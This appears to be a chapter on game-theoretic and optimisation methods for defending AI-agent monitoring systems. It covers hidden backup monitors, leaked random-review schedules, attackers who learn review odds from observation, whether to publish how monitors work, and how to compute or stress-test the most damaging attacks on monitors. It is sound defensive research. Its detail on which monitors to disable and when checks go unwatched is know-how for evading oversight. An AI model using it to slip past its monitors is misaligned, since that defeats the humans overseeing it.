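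Brown and colleagues assume a well-informed attacker for the more practical reason that an attacker may find everything in public sources. They advise the owner of any public website to have an independent red team read it, looking for ways to cause harm. They also argue that a less informed attacker can't do more damage than the model predicts. This is correct for their interdiction models, but a defense plan can keep damage within the prediction and still allow much more than another plan would have.

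### What over-protection costs

Suppose the attacker in the four-monitor example can disable two monitors. An attacker who doesn't know that B backs up A on stream 1 will disable A and C, expecting a loss of 60 + 30 = 90, but B takes over stream 1 and the company loses only 30. A fully informed attacker will disable A and B, causing a loss of 60.

The table shows what happens if the company hardens one monitor and both attackers notice the hardening of any monitor they know about.

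| Hardened monitor | Attacker unaware of B | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and C, loss 30 | A and B, loss 60 |
| A | C and D, loss 50 | C and D, loss 50 |
| B | A and C, loss 30 | C and D, loss 50 |
| C | A and D, loss 20 | A and B, loss 60 |

A planner who assumes a fully informed attacker sees no difference between hardening A and hardening B, since both leave a loss of 50. But against the unaware attacker, hardening A is worse than doing nothing, because it drives the attacker away from a monitor whose loss would have done no harm. If the company hardens B instead, A still works as a decoy. Brown and colleagues likewise note that hiding a defensive asset could cause an attacker to strike a target that is essentially invulnerable. A planner can therefore sensibly use partial knowledge to break ties, by choosing, among the plans that do best against a fully informed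 attacker, the one that also does best against an ignorant one.

Hardening C is a bet that the attacker doesn't know about B. Game theorists model such decisions as *Bayesian games*, in which a player may be one of several *types* and the others know only how likely each type is. Let *q* be the probability that the attacker knows about B. The expected loss is 30 + 20*q* if the company hardens B and 20 + 40*q* if it hardens C, so C is better only when *q* is below one half. Compared with hardening B, hardening C reduces the loss by 10 if the attacker doesn't know about B and increases it by 10 if the attacker does, so one former employee who helped install B would be enough to make C the wrong choice.

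Bailey and Bayrak (2008), in *Shortest Path Network Interdiction with Asymmetric Information*, study a similar advantage on a network where an evader looks for the shortest route, an interdictor blocks parts of it, and the two know different things about the network. In their computations, a model that allowed for this difference gave better results than one in which both sides knew the same things. The advantage comes entirely from the difference, so it shrinks as the evader learns more about the network. In *Shortest Path Network Interdiction with Asymmetric Uncertainty* (2022), the interdictor's own knowledge may also be wrong. The interdictor plans for the possibility that sensors have degraded, and so avoids an obvious plan that works only if a few key measures perform as promised. A company takes the same risk if it relies on one monitor's advertised detection rate.

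Attackers also learn from what they try. In *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information*, the interdictor starts with an incomplete map, blocks part of the network, watches which way the evader goes, and adjusts the next attempt. An attacker who disables A and finds that the company still catches what happens on stream 1 will soon suspect a backup. Keeping the backup secret then reduces the company's loss by 30 only once, and the company loses 60 in the next attack.

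### A leaked schedule

The best odds for a single reviewer are a 2/3 chance of checking stream 1 and a 1/3 chance of checking stream 2. The company's expected loss is then 20, even if the attacker knows the odds. As shown earlier, the loss rises to 40 if the attacker also knows each day's draw, more than the 30 from always checking stream 1.

If the attacker learns the draw on only a share *s* of days, the expected loss is 20 + 20*s*, so random checks beat the fixed schedule as long as fewer than half the draws leak. The best odds stay the same up to that point. This assumes the attacker has to strike on a particular day. An attacker who sees every draw and can wait will find stream 1 unchecked after about three days on average, and will then cause a loss of 60. Even if only one draw in ten leaks, the average wait is about a month.

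So a company can publish the odds of a check, but it has to keep the result of each draw secret. It should make the draw as late as possible, on a machine that the agents can't read, and tell only the reviewer. It should also make sure a check doesn't slow the agent down or leave another visible sign.

Many security games leave out this danger. An, Kempe and colleagues (2012), in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, assume that an attack takes too much preparation for an attacker to see the day's checkpoints and strike immediately. They base this assumption on real cases and advice from security experts. It is plausible for an airport, but much less so for an AI agent that already works inside the system and can act within a second.

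### Attackers who have watched for a while

An and colleagues model an attacker who knows the defender's strategy only from a limited number of observations. The attacker starts with a belief about the odds, sees a few of the defender's draws, updates the belief by Bayes' rule, and attacks the target that then looks best. The defender knows the initial belief and the number of observations.

Suppose the attacker in the reviewer example first believes that all three streams are equally likely to be checked, and gives this belief the weight of three observations, one for each stream. After seeing the reviewer on stream 1 once, the attacker estimates the chances of a check at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Attacking stream 1 still has the highest expected payoff, at 30, compared with 22.5 for stream 2 and 15 for stream 3. A company that is certain of facing this attacker can therefore keep the reviewer on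 stream 1 permanently and lose nothing.

After seeing the reviewer on stream 1 three times in a row, the attacker expects 20 from stream 1 and 25 from stream 2, and switches to stream 2. Permanently checking stream 1 now loses the company 30. Against an attacker with exactly three observations, the company does best by checking stream 1 about 78 per cent of the time and stream 2 about 22 per cent, for an expected loss of 18, compared with 20 under the usual odds. The two extra observations reduce the company's advantage from 20 to 2. A company that planned for one observation when the attacker had three does worse than one that assumed full knowledge.

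An and colleagues measured how much such misjudgements hurt the defender in random games with five targets, one guard and payoffs between −100 and 100. The table gives the defender's average shortfall compared with a correct estimate.

| Actual observations | Defender plans for 1 | Plans for 5 | Plans for 10 | Plans for full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 23.4 | 0 | 8.2 | 35.9 |
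| 10 | 41.0 | 21.7 | 0 | 26.2 |

Overestimating the number of observations the attacker has made usually harms the defender less than underestimating it by the same amount. The plan that assumes the attacker has full knowledge appears to do poorly in these experiments, but the set-up favours the alternatives. In most of the experiments, the attacker's initial belief carried as much weight as 55 observations, so ten real ones barely changed it. The defender also knew that belief exactly. As the number of observations grows, the best plan approaches the full-knowledge plan and its advantage over that plan shrinks.

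More observation doesn't always help the attacker. In one example from An and colleagues, with two targets worth 1 and 0.99, the defender's expected loss falls from 0.497 to 0.469 when the attacker makes two observations instead of one. They warn that a plan relying on this effect could backfire badly if the defender's estimate of the number of observations is slightly off. A more dependable result is that defenders do better when surveillance costs more, because attackers then watch less. A follow-up paper, *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, examines how the attacker decides when to stop watching and strike.

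Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, reply that a defender in a zero-sum game can mostly ignore the problem. They compare a defender who plans for full knowledge with one who somehow knows that the attacker has exactly *k* observations. With *m* guards who can each cover up to *d* targets, and payoffs between −1 and 1, the difference is at most

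2√(ln(*mdk* + 1)/*k*) + 2/(*mdk* + 1)

The number of targets doesn't appear in the formula, so the guarantee is the same for a thousand streams as for three. With one reviewer who checks one stream at a time, it limits the difference to about 0.45 after 100 observations and 0.17 after 1,000. This guarantee is loose, and the real difference can be far smaller. In the reviewer example, it is only 0.03 on this scale after three observations.

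The result doesn't carry over to games that aren't zero-sum. Blum and colleagues construct one in which the difference stays close to one half, even after many observations. This can happen in the variant with customer data on stream 2, where the usual odds make the streams equally attractive to the attacker but an attack on stream 2 does the company far more damage. An attacker who relies on observed frequencies will find, about half the time, that stream 1 got slightly more than its share of checks, and will attack stream 2. The company's average loss approaches 40 instead of the calculated 20, and further observations don't reduce it. Moving one percentage point of checks to stream 2 would break the tie for an attacker who knows the odds exactly. But sampling error doesn't fall to one percentage point until the attacker has seen more than 2,200 draws, which takes six years at one draw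 a day.

This weakens an argument in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety*, which calls assuming an observant attacker a conservative design principle because a policy that works despite partial leaks will probably work in milder conditions. That is true in a zero-sum game, but if the attacker wants something other than the defender's loss, a plan designed for a perfect observer can do worse against a poor observer.

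### Secrecy and deception

A defender might also hide the plan itself or lie about it, but in several models the best choice is to do neither. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) studies a defender who protects several locations without knowing which one the attacker prefers, and finds that the defender would rather have the attacker see the allocation. Visible protection may divert the attack to a less harmful location, which hidden protection cannot do.

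*Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) models a defender who can tell the truth, stay silent or lie. Silence or a lie can be the best choice, but only if the defender has private information, such as costs or values that the attacker doesn't know. Otherwise, a rational attacker can work out what the defender did, even if the defender keeps it secret.

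Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, give numerical examples. In one, a defender protects a target worth 20 with either patrols or lasting equipment. For nine defenders in ten, patrols cost nothing extra. For the tenth they cost 4, and the attacker can't tell which kind of defender this is. The tenth defender can buy equipment and pretend to have patrols, at a cost of 2. In the first period, an attack succeeds one time in three against patrols and one time in two against equipment. An attacker who knew about the equipment would expect to gain 10. One who hears only the claim of patrols expects

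0.9 × 20/3 + 0.1 × 20/2 = 7

The lie therefore deters an attack that costs the attacker between 7 and 10. If the attack costs less, the attacker goes ahead despite the lie, and if it costs more, the truth is enough to deter it. Consistent with this, Zhuang and colleagues find deception at attack costs of 8 and 9, but not at 6 or 10, in the version where the attacker never learns what the defender bought. If the attacker can see the previous period's defences, deception works for one period at most.

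Such cases were relatively rare in their model, much rarer than secrecy is in practice. They suspect this is partly because the model assumes fully rational players. Their method also doesn't search automatically for strategies that mix truth and lies. They add that deception may help the defender in the short run but damage its credibility later. That would be a serious problem for a company, because its own reviewers and auditors have to believe what it says about its monitors.

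Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015) argue for secrecy on different grounds, that it limits the harm from misjudging the attacker's goals. A government that reveals its defenses may spend too much on the targets it thinks the attacker values most and leave others undefended, like stream 3 in the reviewer example. Under secrecy, the best plan in their model gives every target some protection. However, some of this benefit must come from spreading the checks, which a company can also do openly.

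### Should developers publish how their monitoring works?

If a developer publishes nothing about its monitors, the public has to take its safety claims on trust, including any figure for the share of activity it monitors. Publishing details also lets outsiders find faults, and announcing checks can deter violations, as in the inspection game.

However, a developer often can't tell which details are harmless. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent seemed useless to an attacker until the government team combined them. Published descriptions may also end up in the training data of later models, which would teach agents about the monitors that watch them. Brown and colleagues faced the same conflict over government websites. They called for balancing the public's right to know against the risk of advertising weaknesses, but didn't define that balance.

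The four kinds of knowledge help a company decide what to make public. It can publish the odds of review if it chose them on the assumption that the attacker would know them, but not the random draw that determines what gets reviewed. It can also publish detection rates for broad classes of harmful action, which let outsiders judge the system. But a message that tells an agent exactly why the monitor blocked it reveals the result of an attempt. The company can tell testers more than the public if they agree to keep it confidential.

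Layout is the difficult part, because a company can't change it quickly. But the company can calculate how much a disclosure would increase the loss from an attack. With nothing hardened and an attack budget of 2, revealing that B backs up A raises the loss from 30 to 60. If the company first hardens B and C, the attacker disables A and D whether or not they know about the backup, and the loss is 20. When revealing a fact would greatly raise the loss, it usually points to a weakness that the company should fix before it publishes anything or a former employee reveals the fact.

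## How is the most damaging attack computed?

The surest way to find the most damaging attack is to list every plan within the attack budget, work out the operator's best response to each, and keep the worst. For the four monitors and a budget of 2, this takes six calculations. But an attacker who can disable 5 components out of 200 has

(200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 2,535,650,040

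plans to choose from. A computer that solves the operator's problem in a hundredth of a second would need about 293 days to go through them, and with a budget of 6 it would need 26 years. A defender who wanted to compare every way of hardening five components would have to repeat the whole search more than 2.5 billion times.

Testing a random sample of plans is quicker but tends to miss the worst ones. *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (Alderson, Brown and colleagues, 2011) modelled 7,600 people crossing the seven bridges of old Königsberg, whose journeys averaged 37.6 minutes. Destroying two bridges at random added 18.9 minutes on average, while destroying the worst pair added 44.5.

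### How hard is the problem in theory?

Kevin Wood of the Naval Postgraduate School proved in 1993 that a basic interdiction problem, reducing the flow through a network by cutting a limited number of links, is *NP-complete* even if every link is equally easy to cut. A yes-or-no problem is in the class *NP* if a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody has found a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem in reasonable time as the cases get larger, and most theorists believe that none exists.

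An attack plan is easy to check, because solving the operator's problem once gives the loss. Checking a defence plan is harder, because it requires finding the worst attack against it. The three-stage problem is at least as hard as the attacker's problem, because it becomes the attacker's problem when the defender has no money to spend. If the operator's problem is linear, deciding whether some defence keeps the loss below a given level is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and is probably larger.

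Attacks that take several steps can be harder still. *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2013) proves that choosing which steps to block is *PSPACE-complete*. It is therefore among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though solving it may take an enormous amount of time.

These results describe the worst cases anyone could construct. If the theorists are right, no method is fast on every system, but the most damaging attack on a particular company's system may still be easy to compute.

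### Why picking one component at a time fails

A *greedy* method is a shortcut that picks the most damaging single target, then repeatedly adds the target that increases the damage most until the budget runs out. With the four monitors, it fails to find the most damaging attack once the attacker can disable two.

| Attack budget | Chosen one at a time | Loss | True worst plan | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
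| 1 | C | 30 | C | 30 |
| 2 | C, D | 50 | A, B | 60 |
| 3 | C, D and either A or B | 50 | A, B, C | 90 |
| 4 | All four | 110 | All four | 110 |

Picking one target at a time misses the pair A and B because B backs up A. Neither is worth disabling alone, so the method does not select either one first. Without monitor B, the loss would be a plain sum, 60A + 30C + 20D, and picking one target at a time would always give the right answer.

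The error can be any size. If streams 2 and 3 each carried only a thousand actions an hour, the method would give a worst-case loss of 2 for a budget of 2, when the true figure is 60. Testing every pair would fix this example but would fail on a stream with three monitors. The shortcut is therefore least reliable for systems with many backups, whose owners may have taken the most care.

It sometimes works, as in Königsberg, where the most damaging single bridge to lose is also in the most damaging pair, and both bridges in that pair are in the most damaging three. Alderson and colleagues say that larger systems typically don't follow this pattern. Even in Königsberg, ranking the bridges by traffic would have misled an attacker, since the busiest bridge was the third most damaging to lose and the second busiest was the sixth.

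### Turning two problems into one

Standard optimisation software can maximise or minimise, but the attacker's problem is a maximisation with a minimisation inside it. *Duality* turns this into a single maximisation. Every linear minimisation problem that has a best solution has a *dual*, a maximisation problem with the same best value, which can replace the inner minimisation. In the monitor example, the dual has an unknown for each stream, which is the amount by which the loss would rise if the stream grew by one action. This amount is 0 if some monitor can read the extra action and 1 if none can.

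With *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ as the prices of the three streams, the attacker's whole problem for a budget of 2 becomes

max 60*p*₁ + 30*p*₂ + 20*p*₃

subject to *p*₁ ≤ A, *p*₁ ≤ B, *p*₂ ≤ C, *p*₃ ≤ D and A + B + C + D ≤ 2

where A, B, C and D are each 0 or 1. The price of stream 1 can reach 1 only if the attacker disables both A and B, so the first two limits replace the product A × B in the original loss formula. The software now chooses the attack and the prices together, because both serve to make the same total as large as possible. The result is a *mixed-integer programme*, a linear problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.

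The limits take this simple form because of a technique that Brown and colleagues recommend. They leave an attacked monitor available but add a penalty for every action it reads, high enough that the operator gains nothing by using it. A penalty of 1 is enough here, since leaving an action unread also carries a penalty of 1. If the attack instead reduced the monitor's capacity to zero, the dual would contain products of attack variables and dual variables, which are awkward to handle.

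They also warn that the penalty should be as small as possible. The software first finds an upper bound on the answer by allowing fractional attacks, such as disabling half of A. With a penalty of 1, this bound is 60, which is already the right answer. With a penalty of 10, the limit *p*₁ ≤ A becomes *p*₁ ≤ 10A, and the other limits change in the same way. Attacking a tenth of each monitor would then count as disabling all four, and the bound would rise to 110, which is too high to be useful.

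The single programme works for small systems. *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids* (Salmeron, Wood and Baldick, 2009) reports that solving it took up to three minutes for a test grid with 48 junctions. For a realistic grid with a few thousand junctions, a personal computer ran out of memory before it could generate the programme.

### Proposals and replies

*Benders decomposition*, which Jacques Benders published in 1962, alternates between two smaller problems. The first finds the operator's best response to a given attack, and the second finds the most damaging attack on an operator limited to the operating plans found so far. A real operator has more plans available, so the second problem gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The first gives a lower bound, because the attacker can cause at least the loss that remains after the operator's best response.

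Suppose the attack budget is 2 and the operator starts by sending stream 1 through A, stream 2 through C and stream 3 through D. An operator who never changed this plan would lose 60A + 30C + 20D, so the attacker proposes A and C, for an apparent loss of 90. The real operator moves stream 1 to B and loses only 30. The worst-case loss is therefore between 30 and 90.

Under the plan that sends stream 1 through B, the loss would be 60B + 30C + 20D. An operator with both plans uses the one with the smaller loss, so attacking A and C now causes a loss of only 30, and the attacker switches to A and B.

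| Round | Operating plans available | Attacker's proposal | Upper bound | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stream 1 through A | A and C | 90 | 30 |
| 2 | Stream 1 through A or through B | A and B | 60 | 60 |

The operator has no good response to the second proposal, and the true loss from it equals the upper bound. This proves that no attack on two monitors can do more damage, although the calculation covered only two of the six pairs.

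On larger systems, the main difficulty is the number of rounds. Each reply from the operator adds a condition to the attacker's problem, and Alvarez (2004) found in *Interdicting electrical power grids* that run times rose as these conditions accumulated.

### A grid with 5,000 junctions

Salmeron and colleagues made the method work on a real regional grid in the United States by finding a simpler upper bound. After testing an attack, they take the loss it caused and add, for each component still working, the loss of everything that component carries. In the monitor example, attacking A and C causes a loss of 30 while B carries 60 and D carries 20, so no attack can cause a loss of more than 30 + 60B + 20D. They call the method *global Benders decomposition*. The operator's side uses ordinary power-flow calculations, which engineers already know and trust.

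This bound assumes that losing a component never reduces the power delivered by more than the component was carrying, and that repairing one never reduces it at all. That isn't always true. Suppose two lines of equal admittance, meaning that they share the current equally, connect two junctions. One line can carry 100 megawatts and the other 10. The larger line can deliver 100 megawatts alone, but the two together can deliver only 20, because the smaller line reaches its limit at 10. Salmeron and colleagues saw no loss above the bound in thousands of rounds, so they felt safe using it. A company would have to check the same assumption for its monitors. The assumption would fail, for example, if one monitor's crash set off so many alerts that reviewers stopped reading those from another.

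The grid had over 5,000 junctions, 5,000 lines, 1,000 transformers and 500 generating units. Each calculation ran on a laptop for an hour, or until the upper bound was within 1 per cent of the best attack found. In the two cases below, the attacker has 15 units of effort, and disabling a line takes 1 unit, a junction 2 and a substation 3.

| Attacker's aim | Worst plan found | Peak power lost | Energy lost before repair | Rounds and time | Remaining gap |
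|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut as much peak power as possible | 6 lines, 3 junctions, 1 substation | 8.4 gigawatts | 232 gigawatt-hours | 164 in 60 minutes | 10.9% |
| Cut as much energy as possible before repairs finish | 5 substations | About 6.3 gigawatts | 1,095 gigawatt-hours | 389 in 57 minutes | 1% |

The two plans differ because substations take much longer to repair than lines. A monitoring team would also have to choose between measuring the worst hour and measuring the total time until everything works again. All the calculations for total energy reached the 1 per cent target, but those for peak power stopped with an average gap of 6.5 per cent and a maximum of 10.9 per cent.

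Salmeron and colleagues also tried a stronger assumption, that the damage from losing components is only a fraction of what they carry. This gave the same answer for the energy case in about a tenth of the time. But if the fraction is too small, the upper bound becomes false, and the output may not show this.

A company with a few hundred monitors, record stores and channels has a small system by comparison, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle to analysing it if a linear model describes the operator's choices reasonably well.

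### Adding the defender's choice

In 2009, Salmeron and colleagues couldn't yet choose the best defence for a grid of this size. They suggested drawing up several affordable defence plans and finding the worst attack against each. This is still sensible for a company with only a few options.

*Column-and-constraint generation* searches all the defence plans without listing them. Zeng and Zhao (2013) developed it for planning under uncertainty in general, in *Solving two-stage robust optimization problems using a column-and-constraint generation method*. The defender keeps a list of attacks and finds the defence that does best against that list. The calculation includes a separate set of operating decisions for each listed attack, so the operator can respond to each one differently. These extra unknowns are the "columns", and the "constraints" tie them to the defence plan and the loss. The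 defender then finds the worst attack against the chosen defence and adds it to the list.

Suppose the company can harden one monitor and the attack budget is 2. With nothing hardened, the worst attack disables A and B, for a loss of 60. If that were the only possible attack, hardening A would reduce the loss to 0. But the attacker would respond by disabling C and D, for a loss of 50. With both attacks on the list, hardening A or B leaves a loss of 50, and hardening C or D leaves 60. So no defence can reduce the loss below 50, and hardening A limits it to 50. The bounds have swapped roles because a short list of attacks makes the defender's position look better than it is.

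Benders decomposition can also solve this problem, but in each round it adds only an estimate based on dual values, while Zeng and Zhao's method adds a full set of operating decisions. An earlier version of their paper, *Solving Two-stage Robust Optimization Problems by A Constraint-and-Column Generation Method*, reports that their method was about ten times faster than Benders decomposition on a facility-location and shipping problem.

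Alderson and colleagues used the same idea for Königsberg, where the "operator" is a crowd of travellers and congestion makes the problem nonlinear. They calculated which one to four bridges to defend against two or three attacks. Solving every case took less than 20 minutes in total on a laptop, with a tolerance of 1 per cent. In each case, the method had to find the worst attack against 3 to 12 of the 7 to 35 possible defence plans. The saving is modest because they chose a tiny example for illustration.

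They also note that if the software stops before it has found the worst attack, it may return one already on the list, and the calculation can then get stuck in a loop. They prevent this by forbidding repeats, but they don't update the bounds in those rounds because the results may no longer be valid.

The basic method assumes a fixed set of possible attacks, but hardening a monitoring system changes which attacks are possible. *Two-Stage Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Uncertainty* (Zeng and Wang, 2022) gives three variants for this situation. The operator may also face yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to move a whole stream to another monitor or stop a run, which complicate the method further. According to *Column Generation in Column-and-Constraint Generation for Adjustable Robust Optimization* (Lefebvre, Schmidt and Thürauf, 2023), the method scales well when the operator's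 decisions can take any value in a range, but whole-number decisions soon make the problems too large to solve exactly in reasonable time.

Ghorbani-Renani, González and Barker (2021), in *A decomposition approach for solving tri-level defender-attacker-defender problems*, studied interdependent infrastructure networks in Shelby County, Tennessee, using a model that also schedules repair crews. Their method alternates between two two-stage problems and clearly outperformed an older exact method, especially when the budgets were large. The computation still grows exponentially with the size of the system and depends heavily on how many components the attacker and defender may choose from. They therefore shortlisted components beforehand, using measures of how central each one is. This saves time, but the method can't find an attack on a component left off the shortlist.

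A defender may also want to see every defence that is equally good. *Tri-Level Optimization Algorithms for Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Network Models* (Lazzaro, 2016) develops a search that finds all the best and nearly best plans. For the monitors and a budget of 2, it would return hardening A and hardening B as separate options. Seeing both is useful because, as shown above, hardening B is better if the attacker might not know that B exists.

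### Randomised checks

When the defender checks at random, the solution assigns a probability to each possible schedule, and there can be an enormous number of schedules. A team that checks 10 out of 200 streams each day can choose from more than 22 quadrillion combinations. The *double-oracle method* of McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, builds a solution from a small number of them. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a player's best response to the other player's current strategy.

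In the example with one reviewer and three streams, worth 60, 30 and 20, suppose the reviewer can at first check only stream 1 and the attacker can attack only stream 1. The attacker's best response to a permanent check on stream 1 is to attack stream 2, so the method adds that attack. The reviewer's best response to an attack on stream 2 is to check stream 2, so the method adds that check. In the resulting game, with two checks and two attacks, the reviewer checks stream 1 two-thirds of the time and stream 2 one-third, for an expected loss of 20.

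The method then looks for better responses outside this small game. Attacking stream 3 also gains 20, so the attacker has no reason to add it. In the small game, the attacker chooses stream 1 a third of the time and stream 2 two-thirds of the time. If the reviewer checked stream 3 against those odds, the company would lose 40 instead of 20, so the reviewer has no reason to add it either. Since neither side can improve, the odds from the small game are also the best possible for the full game.

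McMahan, Gordon and Blum used the method to plan a robot's route past sensors that an adversary had placed, and reported that their algorithms were at least ten times faster than solving the full game directly. Such savings aren't guaranteed, because in some games that unfold over several moves the number of rounds grows exponentially. The method for reading alerts by Tong and colleagues, described earlier, is a variant that uses learned responses. Learned responses may not be the best ones, so this variant can't prove that its answer is optimal.

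### Attacks that take several steps

Disabling a set of monitors is a single move, but a real intruder may need to get into a building, then reach a machine, then obtain a password. Letchford and Vorobeychik model such an attacker as a planner. Each action has a cost, conditions that must hold first, and effects that may make other actions possible. The attacker picks the sequence that maximizes the value of the goals reached minus the cost of the actions. In this model the defender interdicts by paying for measures that make some actions impossible, and the attacker then looks for a way around them.

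Analysts often represent such attacks as a graph of every situation the attacker could reach. Because the graph grows exponentially with the number of facts that describe a situation, Letchford and Vorobeychik keep a short list of attack plans instead. They choose the best defensive measures against that list, then use planning software to find the attacker's best way around those measures. If the new plan does better than the attacker's best option in the current solution, they add it to the list and repeat.

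The tests used 20 problems from a 2006 planning competition, ranging from 46 actions and one goal to 490 actions and 27 goals. With an exact planner in every round, most of the problems could not be solved. With a fast planner that doesn't guarantee the best plan, all but one took between 10 and 100 seconds. A weak planner could miss a way around the measures and end the search too early, so an exact planner has to confirm the final answer.

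Computing the defense was many orders of magnitude faster than computing the best attack on the undefended system. The first set of measures already removes so many of the attacker's options that the remaining planning problems are much smaller.

A greedy method, which repeatedly finds the attacker's best plan and blocks one of its goals, did almost as well as the exact method and used about a tenth of the memory on the larger problems. It was faster on the small problems but slower on many of the larger ones. Its success is consistent with the failure on the four monitors, because this method recalculates the attacker's whole plan after every step and can therefore account for combinations of actions that picking single targets would miss. The competition problems also weren't designed to represent security systems, and the method might do worse on a system with many backups.

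Uncertainty about the attacker increased the computation required. Letchford and Vorobeychik created up to nine types of attacker with different starting capabilities. On three of the four problems they tried, the defender did only slightly worse when all the types were merged into one. With more general uncertainty about the outcomes of actions, the method ran out of memory on all the competition problems.

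### What an optimality gap tells a defender

After the first round on the four monitors, the most damaging attack found causes a loss of 30, and the upper bound is 90. The distance between these two values, usually given as a percentage, is called the *optimality gap*. A defender who looked only at the attacks found so far would know that the worst case is at least 30, but not that another attack causes twice that loss. With the upper bound, the defender also knows that no attack can cause a loss of more than 90.

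For the attack on the grid's peak power, the gap of 10.9 per cent means that no plan within the same budget could cut much more than 9.3 gigawatts, compared with the 8.4 found. The calculation was unfinished after an hour, but a planner could already use this limit to decide how much reserve to hold. A week of testing that finds no new attack gives no such limit, because the testers may have found the worst attack or may have run out of ideas.

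Bounds also let a defender compare two defences before solving either problem completely. If the attacker has a budget of 2, a defender who has found one attack that causes damage of 60 with C hardened, and has an upper bound of 50 on the damage with A hardened, knows that A is the better choice. If the attack found had caused damage of only 40, the defender would have to keep searching.

The guarantee covers only the attacks that the model includes. If A and B shared a log, as in the earlier example, but the model omitted the log, the calculation for a budget of 1 would return a worst-case loss of 30 with a gap of zero, although the true worst-case loss would be 60.

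## How are damaging attacks found when no reliable model exists?

The four monitors were easy to model because each one either worked or didn't. A real monitoring system also contains language models that score an agent's run and people who read the alerts, and nobody has a formula that predicts what either will do in a given case. An optimality gap doesn't help here because it only covers attacks within a mathematical model, so defenders have to try attacks and see what happens.

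### Why monitors and reviewers resist modelling

A language model used as a monitor is harder to describe mathematically than a pipeline, whose capacity an engineer can measure once and put in a formula. The monitor turns thousands of words into a score, using billions of numbers learned in training rather than designed. A small change in wording may change the score, and the developer can't list in advance which changes will. The text can also be ambiguous. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) points out that one sentence may be a historical question, an academic discussion or a request for help with an attack, and that the context may not settle which.

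*The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies a classical result about computer programs to AI governance, showing that no monitor can determine, for every possible program, whether its next action will break a policy. A company can avoid this theoretical limit by restricting what its agents may run, for example to twenty fixed commands. But many agents are useful because they write their own code in general-purpose languages such as Python. A monitor judging arbitrary code will miss some violations, raise some false alarms, or both.

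Human reviewers are hard to model because they get tired and because the alerts they have already seen that day affect how they judge the next one. A model could assign them an average reading time and error rate, but an attacker may be able to choose a moment when they are doing much worse than average.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes three ways to check systems of this kind. *Formal verification* proves that a property holds throughout a mathematical model, but it works poorly on large systems, so its users often simplify the model or check only parts of it. *Sampling* involves running a simulator many times and looking for failures. *Falsification* also uses a simulator, but steers it towards failures. Sampling and falsification can handle much larger systems, but neither can generally prove that no failure exists.

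### Breaking things at random

In *fault injection*, a tester deliberately causes a fault, such as a stopped log collector or a slow channel, and checks whether the monitoring system still flags a harmless practice action. If a program picks the faults at random, running a thousand trials in a simulator takes little more work than running ten. The tester also doesn't need a theory about where the weak points are, which is useful when such a theory would be wrong.

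Random trials find common weaknesses quickly but can take a long time to find rare damaging combinations. Four monitors form six possible pairs, of which only A and B is damaging, so ten random trials have an 84 per cent chance of finding it. A system with 200 components has 19,900 possible pairs, and if only one is damaging, 1,000 random trials have only a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Random testing doesn't use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones.

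*Importance sampling* speeds this up by drawing rare disturbances more often than they actually occur. Lee and colleagues note that it still doesn't use the order in which events happen.

### Letting the results guide the search

A better search uses each result to choose the next trial. The tester scores every trial by how close the system came to failing, and an optimisation algorithm searches for the trial that brings it closest. One such algorithm, *simulated annealing*, makes small changes to a trial and keeps those that bring the system closer to failure. It also keeps some changes that move the system further from failure, though less often as the search continues, so that it doesn't get stuck on the first weakness it finds.

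Whether this works can depend on the score. A search that scores only the loss can miss the pair A and B, as the greedy method does, because disabling either one alone does no damage. If the score also includes the spare capacity on stream 1, which falls from 60 to 0 when A is disabled, the search is more likely to keep A disabled and try B next.

The simulator only has to run, so it can contain the real monitoring software, and nobody needs to express the operator's decisions as a linear programme. But the search can't find an attack on anything the simulator leaves out, such as a log that A and B share.

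### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures need several events in a particular order. *Adaptive stress testing*, the method of Lee and colleagues, treats the search as a game of many moves. At each step a learning program picks a *disturbance*, which is anything uncertain in the system's surroundings, such as a gust of wind or another driver's swerve. The system under test responds, and the program picks again. Its rewards are

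each step: log(probability of the disturbance)

at the end: *R* if the system failed, −*d* if it did not

*R* is a fixed bonus, and *d* is the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the system was from failing. If the gap between *R* and −*d* is large enough, the program first looks for any failure and then for the most likely one. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities ranks sequences in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose two sequences both end in a missed alert. The program will prefer one in which a channel slows down (probability 0.1) and then a reviewer is away (0.05) to one in which two servers crash (0.001 each), because the first has a combined probability of 0.005 and the second has a combined probability of one in a million.

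That preference suits accidents, but an attacker can slow down a channel on purpose. To look for deliberate disruption, a tester could replace the logarithm at each step with a negative number measuring the resources the attacker would need for that step. The same search would then return the damaging sequence that needs the fewest resources among those it finds, instead of the most likely one.

Lee and colleagues search with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of the choices tried so far and completes each run at random once it leaves the tree. At every branch it weighs an option's average reward against how seldom it has tried that option:

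average reward + *c* × √(ln(visits to this branch) / visits to this option)

Suppose *c* is 1 and the program has visited a branch 100 times. One option has an average reward of 0.6 after 80 visits, and another has 0.5 after 20. Adding the exploration bonus gives them values of 0.84 and 0.98, so the program tries the second option again, although its average is lower. Without the bonus, it might settle too early on a mediocre attack.

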